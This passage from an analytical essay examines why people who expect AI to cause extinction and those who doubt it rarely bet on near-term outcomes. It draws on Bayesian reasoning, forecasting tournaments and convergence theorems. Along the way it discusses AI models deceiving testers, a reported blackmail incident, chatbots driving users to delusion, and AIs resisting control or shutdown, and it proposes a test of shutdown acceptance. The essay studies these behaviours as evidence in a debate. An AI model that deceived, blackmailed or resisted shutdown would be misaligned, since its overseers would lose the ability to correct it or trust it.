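Historical data give Christiano some support. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, another transcript, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, sided with Christiano on the shape of progress. He relied on work by AI Impacts, a group that searched records of many technologies for sudden jumps. Nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps, but even there the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Measured progress in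 computer hardware and software was mostly continuous. These data show that curves seldom jump, but they don't rule out the pessimists' claim that crossing a particular point on a smooth curve can have large consequences.

Bayes' rule doesn't automatically penalise a theory that has no link to the near term. If Yudkowsky borrows the trend forecast, he gives next year's events the same probabilities as Christiano does, so those events don't favour Christiano's theory over his. But he then needs an auxiliary assumption, a further belief that turns a theory into testable predictions. His is that the trend will hold up to some threshold and then break. If that break seemed only one-third likely, his combined account of the path and the end could be no more than one-third likely. Christiano's theory already covers the years before the threshold, so it can gain support when it predicts events that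 a doubter didn't expect. But he too assumes something about systems nobody has seen, namely that the trend continues through the threshold.

### The long middle

Barnett and colleagues deny that the threshold is sharp. They add a thought experiment about people to their Microsoft example. If, over many generations, parents used genetic engineering to make their children smarter, the descendants would eventually be able to defeat everyone else. But humanity would have more than one try at making the technology safe, because problems would show up in the intermediate generations. Barnett and colleagues expect problems with AI to show up in its intermediate versions too.

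Soares had raised the same issue in 2021 in Ngo and Yudkowsky, a transcript of chats between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He thought a key question, whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute, was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition". People could study AI during such a period and might learn enough to align dangerous AI when it came.

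The book's online notes reply that a slow approach hardly helps. They compare AI to captive dragons, which will still roast their owners once mature, even if they grow up slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer, whereas companies have made successive language models more controllable. The dragon analogy assumes what it needs to prove, that nothing learned from young dragons works on adults. But the progress with language models doesn't settle the question either, because none of those models could have defeated its makers.

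In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky cites NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that fell silent after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but its tests had not reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky also cites the fall of France in 1940. The German army crossed the Ardennes forest in a continuous stream of battalions, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

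Yudkowsky thinks the probe would have failed sooner without early trials, but that the trials did not teach NASA enough. A commenter under the essay replied that the disagreement must then be about how much of what is learned from safe experiments carries over to dangerous systems, and that Yudkowsky's arguments don't establish how much does for AI. The criticism is fair, because the examples of space probes and wars show that a gradual approach can end in an irreversible failure but not how often it does.

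The middle may also be shorter than it sounds. If the intervals in Christiano's sketch, six months and then three, kept halving, all the doublings of research speed after the first would together take no more than twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...). Suppose developers need three months to notice, understand and repair a fault. They could make two repairs in the first interval, one in the second and one in all the rest combined. If AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up research, they could make two in every interval. Many gradualists are counting on faster repairs, because they hope to hand much of the safety work to AIs.

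### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on what his account of intelligence had correctly predicted. That account rests on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Anyone whose choices can't fit this pattern can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. Yudkowsky thinks that the pattern is simple enough to appear in any powerful mind, and that such a mind would pursue its goals effectively in situations it had never met.

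In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether predictive successes in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because minds that evolved for running around the savannah had taken people to the Moon. That is good evidence that abilities can reach far beyond the conditions that formed them. But Yudkowsky was explaining something everyone already knew, and Soares reports that some of his own critics credit culture instead. A reader of the debate later made an advance prediction, that bacteria will make consistent trade-offs between energy, amino acids and other resources, but he had seen no data on it. Even if he is right, someone would still have to show that the result bears on misaligned AI.

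Ngo got further with a forecast that had missed. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky focused on AI that repeatedly improves itself, but deep learning later made large gains when researchers simply used far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his own argument had been correct but about the wrong subject, since his claims about self-improvement could still be true and other things had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast of extinction needs the further premise that nothing else will come first and make the argument irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

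Ngo inferred that another surprise on the scale of deep learning would weaken the case for extinction, even if nobody could say in advance what it would be. Yudkowsky replied that he had already allowed for an unforeseen "miracle", though he put the chance of one saving humanity below 10 per cent, and asked why it should happen at that point in his argument. The question was reasonable, because a surprise could also make things worse. Still, the 2008 debate is a rare chance to see how a theory about powerful AI fared as AI improved, and the theory's assumption about what would come first was wrong.

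Yudkowsky did give someone else credit for an advance prediction. In one of the chats in Christiano and colleagues, he told Ngo that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a former head of research there, because Amodei seemed to have made something like a forecast of it. But GPT-3 did not persuade him that the same design would match a human if it had about 1,700 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

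### When the defence is sound

Appealing to different regimes is reasonable when someone has an independent reason to expect a break between them and marks the boundary before knowing which side an awkward observation will fall on. Yudkowsky has such a reason, because embezzlement shows that good behaviour under supervision can end when the stakes change. Soares's boundary is weaker, because he expects to recognise it only when he sees it.

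Someone who holds this view must also treat early evidence consistently. Suppose a pessimist thinks that serious misbehaviour in today's models has a probability of 0.3 if his theory is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If the misbehaviour occurs, the odds on his theory triple. If it doesn't, they must fall to about 78 per cent of their previous value (0.7 ÷ 0.9). He may give good behaviour much less weight than bad, or set both aside as belonging to the wrong regime, but he can't count bad behaviour in favour of his theory and ignore good behaviour.

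The ice cube example shows how a theory could link regimes. Conservation of energy can't be used to predict when half the ice will have melted, but it does imply that the water will then be at about 72°C. Someone with a thermometer could therefore refute the theory long before the ice was gone. Similarly, a pessimist who can't give dates could still make a conditional prediction that connects something measurable in weak systems to his claim about strong ones.

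The sharp left turn suggests a possible test. Researchers could train models to accept shutdown on familiar tasks, then move them to tasks further and further from their training and measure both their skill and their willingness to accept shutdown. If capabilities generalise further than alignment, skill should hold up better than willingness to accept shutdown, and the difference should widen in more capable models. If alignment generalises at least as far, neither should happen. Soares might refuse the test because he expects the failure only at the turn. He would then have to propose some other link between current models and the turn, or accept that nothing seen before the turn can support his view either.

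Sceptics also need a link. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes an exercise in which a participant must place a cup on the floor where a ball will land after rolling down a ramp. The participant may make partial runs but only one full run. Suppose the ball starts 20 centimetres above a table that is 80 centimetres high and leaves the edge horizontally. Someone who forgets that a rolling ball puts part of its energy into spin will place the cup 80 centimetres from the table, but the ball will land at about 68. Timing a partial run on the ramp would reveal the mistake, because the same laws govern the partial run and the full one.

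The steady improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is a partial run in this sense only if AIs that could get away with resisting their makers behave like AIs that couldn't. Barnett and colleagues could use that assumption to predict that, during their long middle stretch, models won't become more likely to resist control as they get better chances to do so.

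## The view that both sides expect the same near future

Even if the pessimists' theory does have implications for next year's AI systems, contrary to the last view, bets would be just as scarce if those implications matched everyone else's. A pessimist can argue that companies will keep training models to please people, that this training works on systems too weak to gain by resisting, and that next year's chatbots will therefore be more capable, more popular and better behaved than this year's. A sceptic can expect the same chatbots because he thinks developers find and fix faults. In the first section's notation, each theory gives a figure for the event, and a equals b.

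The two explanations differ in what would surprise people. Someone whose theory covers only superintelligence has no reason to be surprised whether today's models stagnate or improve rapidly. If both sides' theories predict the same near future, whatever surprises one side should surprise the other. For example, a lasting collapse in the quality of new models would count against the views of both pessimists and sceptics, but they couldn't bet on it because both think it improbable.

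### The dispute over unfalsifiability

A theory is usually called falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues say that pessimism fails this test. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote about alignment long before today's language models, did not foresee the models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet always found the new evidence compatible with their theory. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or the claims were always vague, Barnett and colleagues think the result is a theory that explains data only after the fact.

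Some defenders of the pessimists reply that a theory can't be unfalsifiable on its own, because evidence tests one theory against another. The complaint can then only mean that pessimism and some rival predict the same things, in which case the rival is just as hard to test. Suppose a room is on fire with a dog inside. One onlooker says that the fire will spread, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. Another agrees about the fire and the heat but thinks the dog will somehow survive. The first onlooker has made several predictions that could be tested against someone who expects the fire to go out by itself, but he disagrees with the second only about what happens to the dog in the end.

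On this account, pessimists risked being wrong when they predicted that general AI was coming and would pursue its own goals, because many people denied it. They lack a testable disagreement only with sceptics who expect much the same kind of AI. Barnett and colleagues come close to being such sceptics, since they expect AIs that can resist control in some circumstances. The defenders conclude that such a sceptic can't argue that being unfalsifiable makes the theory false, but can say that he found it improbable to begin with and expects no evidence to change his mind.

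The reply is sound as far as it goes, but a theory that fits any observation is different from one that makes the same forecast as its rival. Suppose a benchmark's score could finish the year in any of ten bands. Sceptics put half their probability on the band to which the trend points, and a vague theory spreads its probability evenly over all ten. If the score lands where the trend pointed, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 against the vague theory (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and three such years make it 125 to 1. If a pessimist also put half his probability on the trend's band, the result doesn't count against him. On-trend results should therefore have reduced the pessimists' credibility year after year if their theory was vague, but not if they agreed with the sceptics. Only forecasts that the pessimists wrote down beforehand can show whether they were vague or in agreement.

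Christiano's rule that nobody can claim credit afterwards for events both sides expected applies to sceptics as well as pessimists, and neither side has kept to it. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and chatbots that drive users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares present the list as just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and contrast it with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues count the rarity of chatbots caught plotting as evidence against pessimism.

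Each side claims that the evidence is more likely under its own theory than under the other's. Either may be right, but someone who claims this can't also explain the lack of bets by saying that both theories predict the same near future, because the two sides could have bet beforehand on anything that now counts as evidence.

### Whether certainty about the end should show up earlier

Some critics argue that if pessimists are 99 per cent sure of extinction because they understand how intelligence works, that understanding should also let them forecast something sooner. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on earlier nights. Anyone who expected covid to infect millions within five months also had an estimate for the second month.

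Defenders answer with cases in which the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. This example helps the critics, because the same theory gives the atom a 50 per cent chance of lasting one minute and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting ten. An atom still intact after ten minutes would therefore be strong evidence that the half-life estimate was wrong.

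The asteroid comparison, on the other hand, supports the defenders. An asteroid that will hit the Earth and one that will narrowly miss it follow almost the same path for most of the way. Astronomers can tell from early sightings that something large is coming well before they can tell whether it will hit. They can eventually separate the two cases because they know exactly how a hit differs from a miss and can calculate what to measure, whereas pessimists have no comparable calculation.

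Bayes' rule supports a narrower version of the critics' argument. Someone's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If they are at 50 per cent and see a 40 per cent chance of an observation that would raise them to 90 per cent, then not making that observation must lower them to about 23 per cent. If recent events have made pessimists more confident, other events would have made them less confident, and they should be able to say which.

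A pessimist can avoid this by saying that he became more confident through argument, not observation, much as a mathematician comes to believe a theorem through proof. Other pessimists say they became more confident by watching one hopeful plan for alignment after another fail on inspection. That does yield forecasts, for instance that researchers will still lack a clear theory of alignment some years from now. But Barnett and colleagues might well forecast the same, since they think OpenAI made its models more controllable without finding any key solution to alignment.

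Another objection is that sometimes only one side's view is untestable. If Jesus came again tomorrow, people who believe he never will would be wrong, but if he didn't, those who believe he will could go on waiting. Similarly, a catastrophe would refute the sceptics, but no number of years without one would strictly refute pessimists who give no date.

The asymmetry is smaller when forecasts are probabilistic. A believer who gives the event a 1 per cent chance of happening in any one year has to lose a little confidence each year it doesn't happen. After fifty quiet years the likelihood ratio is about 0.6 (0.99⁵⁰), which lowers his confidence from 90 per cent to 84. Pessimists, however, expect extinction only once superintelligence exists, so quiet years before then should barely lower their confidence, while quiet years afterwards should lower it a great deal. The objection is strongest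 against a forecast with neither a date nor a triggering event, and weaker against the pessimists' forecast, provided people can agree on when superintelligence has arrived.

### How much weak evidence it takes

The theories are more likely to give slightly different probabilities to a great many events than to agree exactly, and these small differences might add up.

Bits, the measure used for the Olympiad bet, are logarithms of likelihood ratios, and one can work out before an event how many bits it will supply on average. Suppose theory A gives an event a probability of 0.55, theory B gives it 0.50, and A is true. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and A gains 0.1375 bits. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.9 and A loses 0.1520 bits. Weighting each result by its probability under A gives the expected log likelihood ratio:

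0.55 × 0.1375 − 0.45 × 0.1520 ≈ 0.0072 bits

The average is tiny because the losses nearly cancel the gains. An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on A would need about 880 such independent events to reach 9 to 1, because her odds have to grow by a factor of 81, or 6.34 bits. If the theories had given the event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, she would need two or three.

| Probability under A | Probability under B | Average bits per event if A is true | Events needed to go from 1:9 to 9:1 |
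|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.54 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 53 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 218 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0072 | 880 |

Halving the difference from 0.50 roughly quadruples the number of events needed. These figures are averages, and even after 880 events of the weakest kind, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that the total evidence would favour the wrong theory.

Worse, the calculation assumes that the events are independent, meaning that once you know which theory is true, one result doesn't help you predict the next. AI results rarely meet that condition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on several different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Suppose five benchmarks each produce a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 32. But if a single advance in training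 decided all five, anyone who had seen one result could have predicted the other four, and the combined ratio is still only 2.

Most cases fall between these extremes. If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, then n of them are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If results have a correlation of 0.1, 38 of them provide about as much evidence as 8 independent results, and no number of them provides more evidence than 10 independent ones. So even if the camps differ by five percentage points on each of a thousand related AI questions, the answers may barely change their views.

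### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagree about AI risk expect the same near future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Participants forecast events over short and long periods, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

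The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Sorting the participants by how much they worried about AI, regardless of their credentials, gives a better test of the same-future view. The tournament's full report did this and found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the most and the least concerned, although their largest long-run disagreement was about extinction from AI. By the identity in the first section, people who differ widely about a hypothesis but hardly at all about 45 events must think the events are only weakly related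 to it.

The two sides' agreement about the near future doesn't show why each side expects it. A forecaster whose theory has no implications for 2024 would have extended the current trend, and so would one whose theory implies that the trend will continue. Extending the trend was also a good strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

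Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why participants persuaded each other so little in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. Forecasters have less reason to fear such feedback on a forecast for 2100 than on one for 2024. In support, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

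An honest pessimist would also produce much of this pattern. Yudkowsky expected business as usual followed by a sudden end, and someone who believes that would make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones even without fearing embarrassment. The misjudgement of other people's views fits the psychological account better, but it too has an innocent explanation. Forty-two per cent of the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who mostly talk to others who share a worry will naturally overestimate how common it is. The fear-of-feedback explanation also applies to sceptics as well as believers, since a confident forecast that nothing will go wrong by 2100 is equally safe from correction in the forecaster's lifetime.

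By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who worried about AI had forecast the intervening years about as well as people who didn't.

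Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two sides expected the same things, since one group may guess too high and the other too low and both earn the same score. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and someone's skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen is little evidence about their theory of AI. A better test is to compare the two groups' forecasts on the AI questions.

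### Where the forecasts differed

The experts and the superforecasters did make different forecasts about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
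|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Multiplying the four ratios gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If the general improvement of language models was behind all four results, the combined ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The right figure is probably between the two and closer to 3, because three of the four results are language models' scores on written tests, and the same kind of model later won the gold.

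Evidence this strong is more than one would expect if both sides foresaw the same near future. The order of the Olympiad forecasts even matches the camps. On much the same question, Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, Christiano 8, the tournament's experts 8.6 and its superforecasters, most of them sceptics about AI risk, 2.3. A bet between Yudkowsky and a typical superforecaster would have had a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 2 between Yudkowsky and Christiano. But Yudkowsky got his number by doubling someone else's forecast, so the order may be partly luck.

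But the experts included people who study AI without fearing it, and a superforecaster who had never followed the field could have given low numbers because he didn't know how quickly benchmark scores were rising. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually absorbed in the subject. The experts' better forecasts could therefore reflect knowledge, enthusiasm or concern, and we can't tell which from the group averages. Comparing forecasters by level of concern can separate these explanations. Forecasters broadly agreed in that comparison, though agreement across 45 indicators may hide a real difference on a few about AI.

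The climate questions suggest that enthusiasm played a part. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 and experts 0.60. As with AI, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, but this time they were further from the truth. These were probably different specialists from the ones who forecast AI, but their tendency to expect fast progress looks similar, and it helps to explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

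Whatever its source, the experts' advantage concerned the speed of AI progress, which affects a forecaster's estimate of risk only if he also believes that speed changes the danger. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of rapid progress at 25 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent if progress is rapid and 0.4 per cent if it is slow. His overall figure is 0.8 per cent. If four benchmark results made him certain that progress is rapid, his figure would rise to 2 per cent, and that evidence could raise it no further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the concerned group gave 20 per cent and the sceptics 0.12 per cent, a gap far too wide for such a revision to close. Barnett and Besiroglu had already shown that someone can lose a bet on speed and remain a sceptic.

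The tournament's questions for 2030 have the same limitation. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take AI risk seriously, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts, and if he doesn't, it will be less than 1.1 in favour of the superforecasters. Either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, and a pessimist and a sceptic can agree about that while expecting opposite consequences.

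### Later panels

A survey for 2025 included far more people from the pessimists' side. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

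These forecasts show little sign that worry about AI made people expect a strange near future. On benchmarks, the median forecast was close to the result. The group expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it expected 88 per cent and the result was 80.9. Its largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where it expected 62 per cent and the best system reached 82. It also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many of those who explained their revenue forecasts had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year. These worried forecasters underestimated revenue because they trusted the trend, as Yudkowsky said he and Christiano both would.

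Epoch AI grouped forecasters by when they expected such machines, not by how much they feared them. Those who expected them by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. This shows that groups with different expectations can be equally accurate. Since most respondents were worried about AI, the survey provides little evidence about how sceptics would have done.

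Epoch AI's analysis also describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, who have very different expectations about when AI will transform the world. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards that point. They could therefore make the same correct forecast of next year's benchmark scores and still disagree just as much about when AI will transform the world.

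A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, in which panellists forecast near-term progress on the time horizon, a benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete half the time. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next wave, in which panellists gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. Grouping the time-horizon forecasts by panellists' answers on catastrophe would test the same-future view on AI alone, without hydrogen and carbon capture.

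## The view that only priors and standards of evidence differ

People in every camp have read about mostly the same models, benchmarks and incidents, so they may disagree only because they started from different priors. On the strong form of this view, each camp has reasoned correctly from its own priors, and their views will converge if evidence keeps coming.

Suppose a pessimist gives a 90 per cent probability to H, the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would cause extinction, and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. If they agree about what every observation shows, Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the pessimist's odds stay 81 times the sceptic's. Their probabilities still get closer. Evidence of 200 to 1 in favour of H moves them to 99.9 and 95.7 per cent, and evidence of 200 to 1 against it moves them to 4.3 and 0.06 per cent. Two people whose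 odds differ by a factor of 81 can't be more than 80 points apart, which is where these two start, so any evidence they agree about will narrow the gap.

### The convergence theorems

Several theorems generalize this arithmetic. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces a strong version to the statistician L. J. Savage, who argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth more than zero probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence will therefore eventually agree.

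David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result in 1962. Two people watch the same endless sequence of observations, and each starts with a probability for every way it might go. If they agree about which events are impossible, each is certain that their two forecasts of the rest of the sequence will converge. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a counterpart for hypotheses written as sentences in a formal language, which is closer to how people state theories. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the 1962 theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

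*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) gives another proof, which uses bets. Suppose Ann is certain that an event has a 60 per cent chance in every trial, and Bob is certain that it has a 50 per cent chance. Bob agrees to pay Ann $9 each time it happens, and she agrees to pay him $11 each time it doesn't. Ann expects to gain a dollar a trial (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11), and so does Bob (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9). Over an endless run, each is certain of winning a dollar a trial on average, which the other thinks is impossible. Any disagreement of a fixed size that kept recurring would allow a series of such bets, so people who agree about what is impossible must eventually stop having disagreements of that size.

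On this reasoning, a shortage of bets suggests that two people's forecasts of what they will observe have already converged. This fits Yudkowsky and Christiano's near-term forecasts fairly well, but it doesn't show whether they are any closer to agreeing about extinction.

### Conditions that may fail

Few people in this dispute give H a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but that isn't enough to meet the requirement that neither side rule anything out. The requirement applies to every event the two might assign a probability, including endless patterns of events. Miller and Sanchirico point out that someone who treats all sequences of coin tosses as equally likely looks open-minded, yet is certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require this much initial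 agreement, and that nobody has shown that real communities start with it.

Each person is also certain only by his own probabilities that opinions will merge, and he has no guarantee if the world follows a course to which he gave zero probability. The theorem gives no rate of merging either, and the last section's calculation showed that hundreds of nearly uninformative events might be needed.

Nielsen and Stewart's version requires that the evidence eventually settle every question in dispute. Settling H would take superintelligence, and if the pessimists are right, there will be no long run of observations afterwards. Before then, a pessimist at 90 per cent will stay there however many observations he makes, if he thinks weak systems behave the same whether or not H is true.

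The standard account of learning assumes that people know how probable each observation is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false, and this condition matters most here. Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption and find that two people can come to agree completely about future observations and still disagree about their cause.

Suppose years of testing convince both the pessimist and the sceptic that models deceive their testers in 10 per cent of trials. The pessimist thinks this rate is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, because a dangerous AI would usually hide its deception and only occasionally slip. The sceptic thinks it is a third as likely, because a dangerous AI would have deceived its testers far more often. The pessimist's credence in H rises from 90 to 96.4 per cent, and the sceptic's falls from 10 to 3.6. Both now give the next trial a 10 per cent chance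 of showing deception, so they have nothing to bet on. More trials will give a more exact estimate of the rate but won't change either credence.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that even a tiny doubt about what observations mean can leave people far apart in the long run. This depends on the form of the doubt. In their main example, agreement breaks down if probability falls slowly toward the more extreme meanings, and survives if it falls quickly, as in the tails of a bell curve. That gives the strong view some protection in a mature science, where people have calibrated their instruments, but nobody has calibrated a safety test against a superintelligence.

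### People who know they disagree

Even in the short run, each camp can treat the other's opinion as evidence. Aumann's theorem, cited earlier as a reason to expect few bets, rules out open disagreement between people who share a prior, even if each has private information.

Suppose two doctors both think a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having some disease. Each privately runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The first doctor's test is positive and the second's is negative, so the first announces an 80 per cent chance of disease and the second announces 20. Each can now work out the other's test result from the announcement, so they can't stay at 80 and 20, and both return to 50.

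Yudkowsky, Christiano and the founders of Mechanize know one another's published opinions, so if they are honest and reason as Bayesians, their disagreement must come from different priors.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks that if rational people disagree because their priors differ, they must also disagree about where those priors came from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines each person at an earlier stage, before he has a prior about the matter in hand but with beliefs about how genes and upbringing give people their priors. Hanson calls the probabilities at this stage a pre-prior. He requires a rational person's prior to match his pre-prior after it has been updated on which priors everyone received.

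Suppose a man believes that a coin toss unconnected to AI decided whether he would start at 90 per cent on H and his sister at 10, or the other way round. The result is no evidence about AI, so he ought to hold the same probability for H however the coin landed, not 90 per cent after heads and 10 after tails. To keep his 90, he must believe that he would have started high only in worlds where AI really is more dangerous, and that his sister's prior is no further evidence about AI once he knows his own.

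Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must think that his own prior is correlated with the size of the universe, and that his colleague's is correlated with it only to the extent that it happens to match his own. Neither can attribute the difference to inherited temperament, because inheritance works the same way for both and has no connection with cosmology. People who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

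On Hanson's argument, a pessimist and a sceptic who attribute their disagreement to different priors must also disagree about why those priors differ. The camps do disagree about this. Sceptics attribute pessimism to social circles or to the safety of making forecasts nobody can check, and some pessimists think sceptics have never engaged with the arguments. Superforecasters can point to a record of accuracy, though on short-range questions. A pessimist might point to twenty years spent thinking about AI, but Hanson would count that as information the pessimist could share, not as a prior.

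One response is to reject Hanson's requirement. All reasoning starts from some belief that nobody can justify further, and anyone who gave up every belief whose causes had nothing to do with its truth might have none left. But rejecting the requirement without limit goes too far. Hanson borrows the case of a person who learns that experimenters altered his brain to make him believe that fleas sing, and few people would say that he should go on believing it. Both sides can reasonably keep their priors for now, provided each can say why its own starting point was more likely to be right.

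### How auxiliary assumptions produce the disagreement

Differing priors could explain a lasting disagreement, but not a shortage of bets. The identity in the first section implies that two people with different priors who agreed about the likelihoods would make different forecasts of any event that bore on H, so they should find plenty to bet on. The strong view must therefore rely on the claim that the two sides disagree about what an observation shows, even when both have seen it.

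The strong view therefore depends on the claim that the two sides disagree about what an observation shows, even when both have seen it.

The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. When the prediction fails, it follows only that something in the set is wrong, and people can disagree about which part to give up.

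When a prediction fails, Bayes' rule lowers a person's confidence in the theory and in each assumption behind the prediction by amounts that depend on how strongly they believed each one beforehand. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used the rule to explain why astronomers kept Newton's theory when the Moon's motion didn't fit their calculations. He supposed that they were 90 per cent confident in the theory and 60 per cent confident that tidal friction was too small to matter. With plausible likelihoods, the mismatch lowered their confidence in the theory only to 89.8 per cent, but in the friction assumption to 0.3 per cent.

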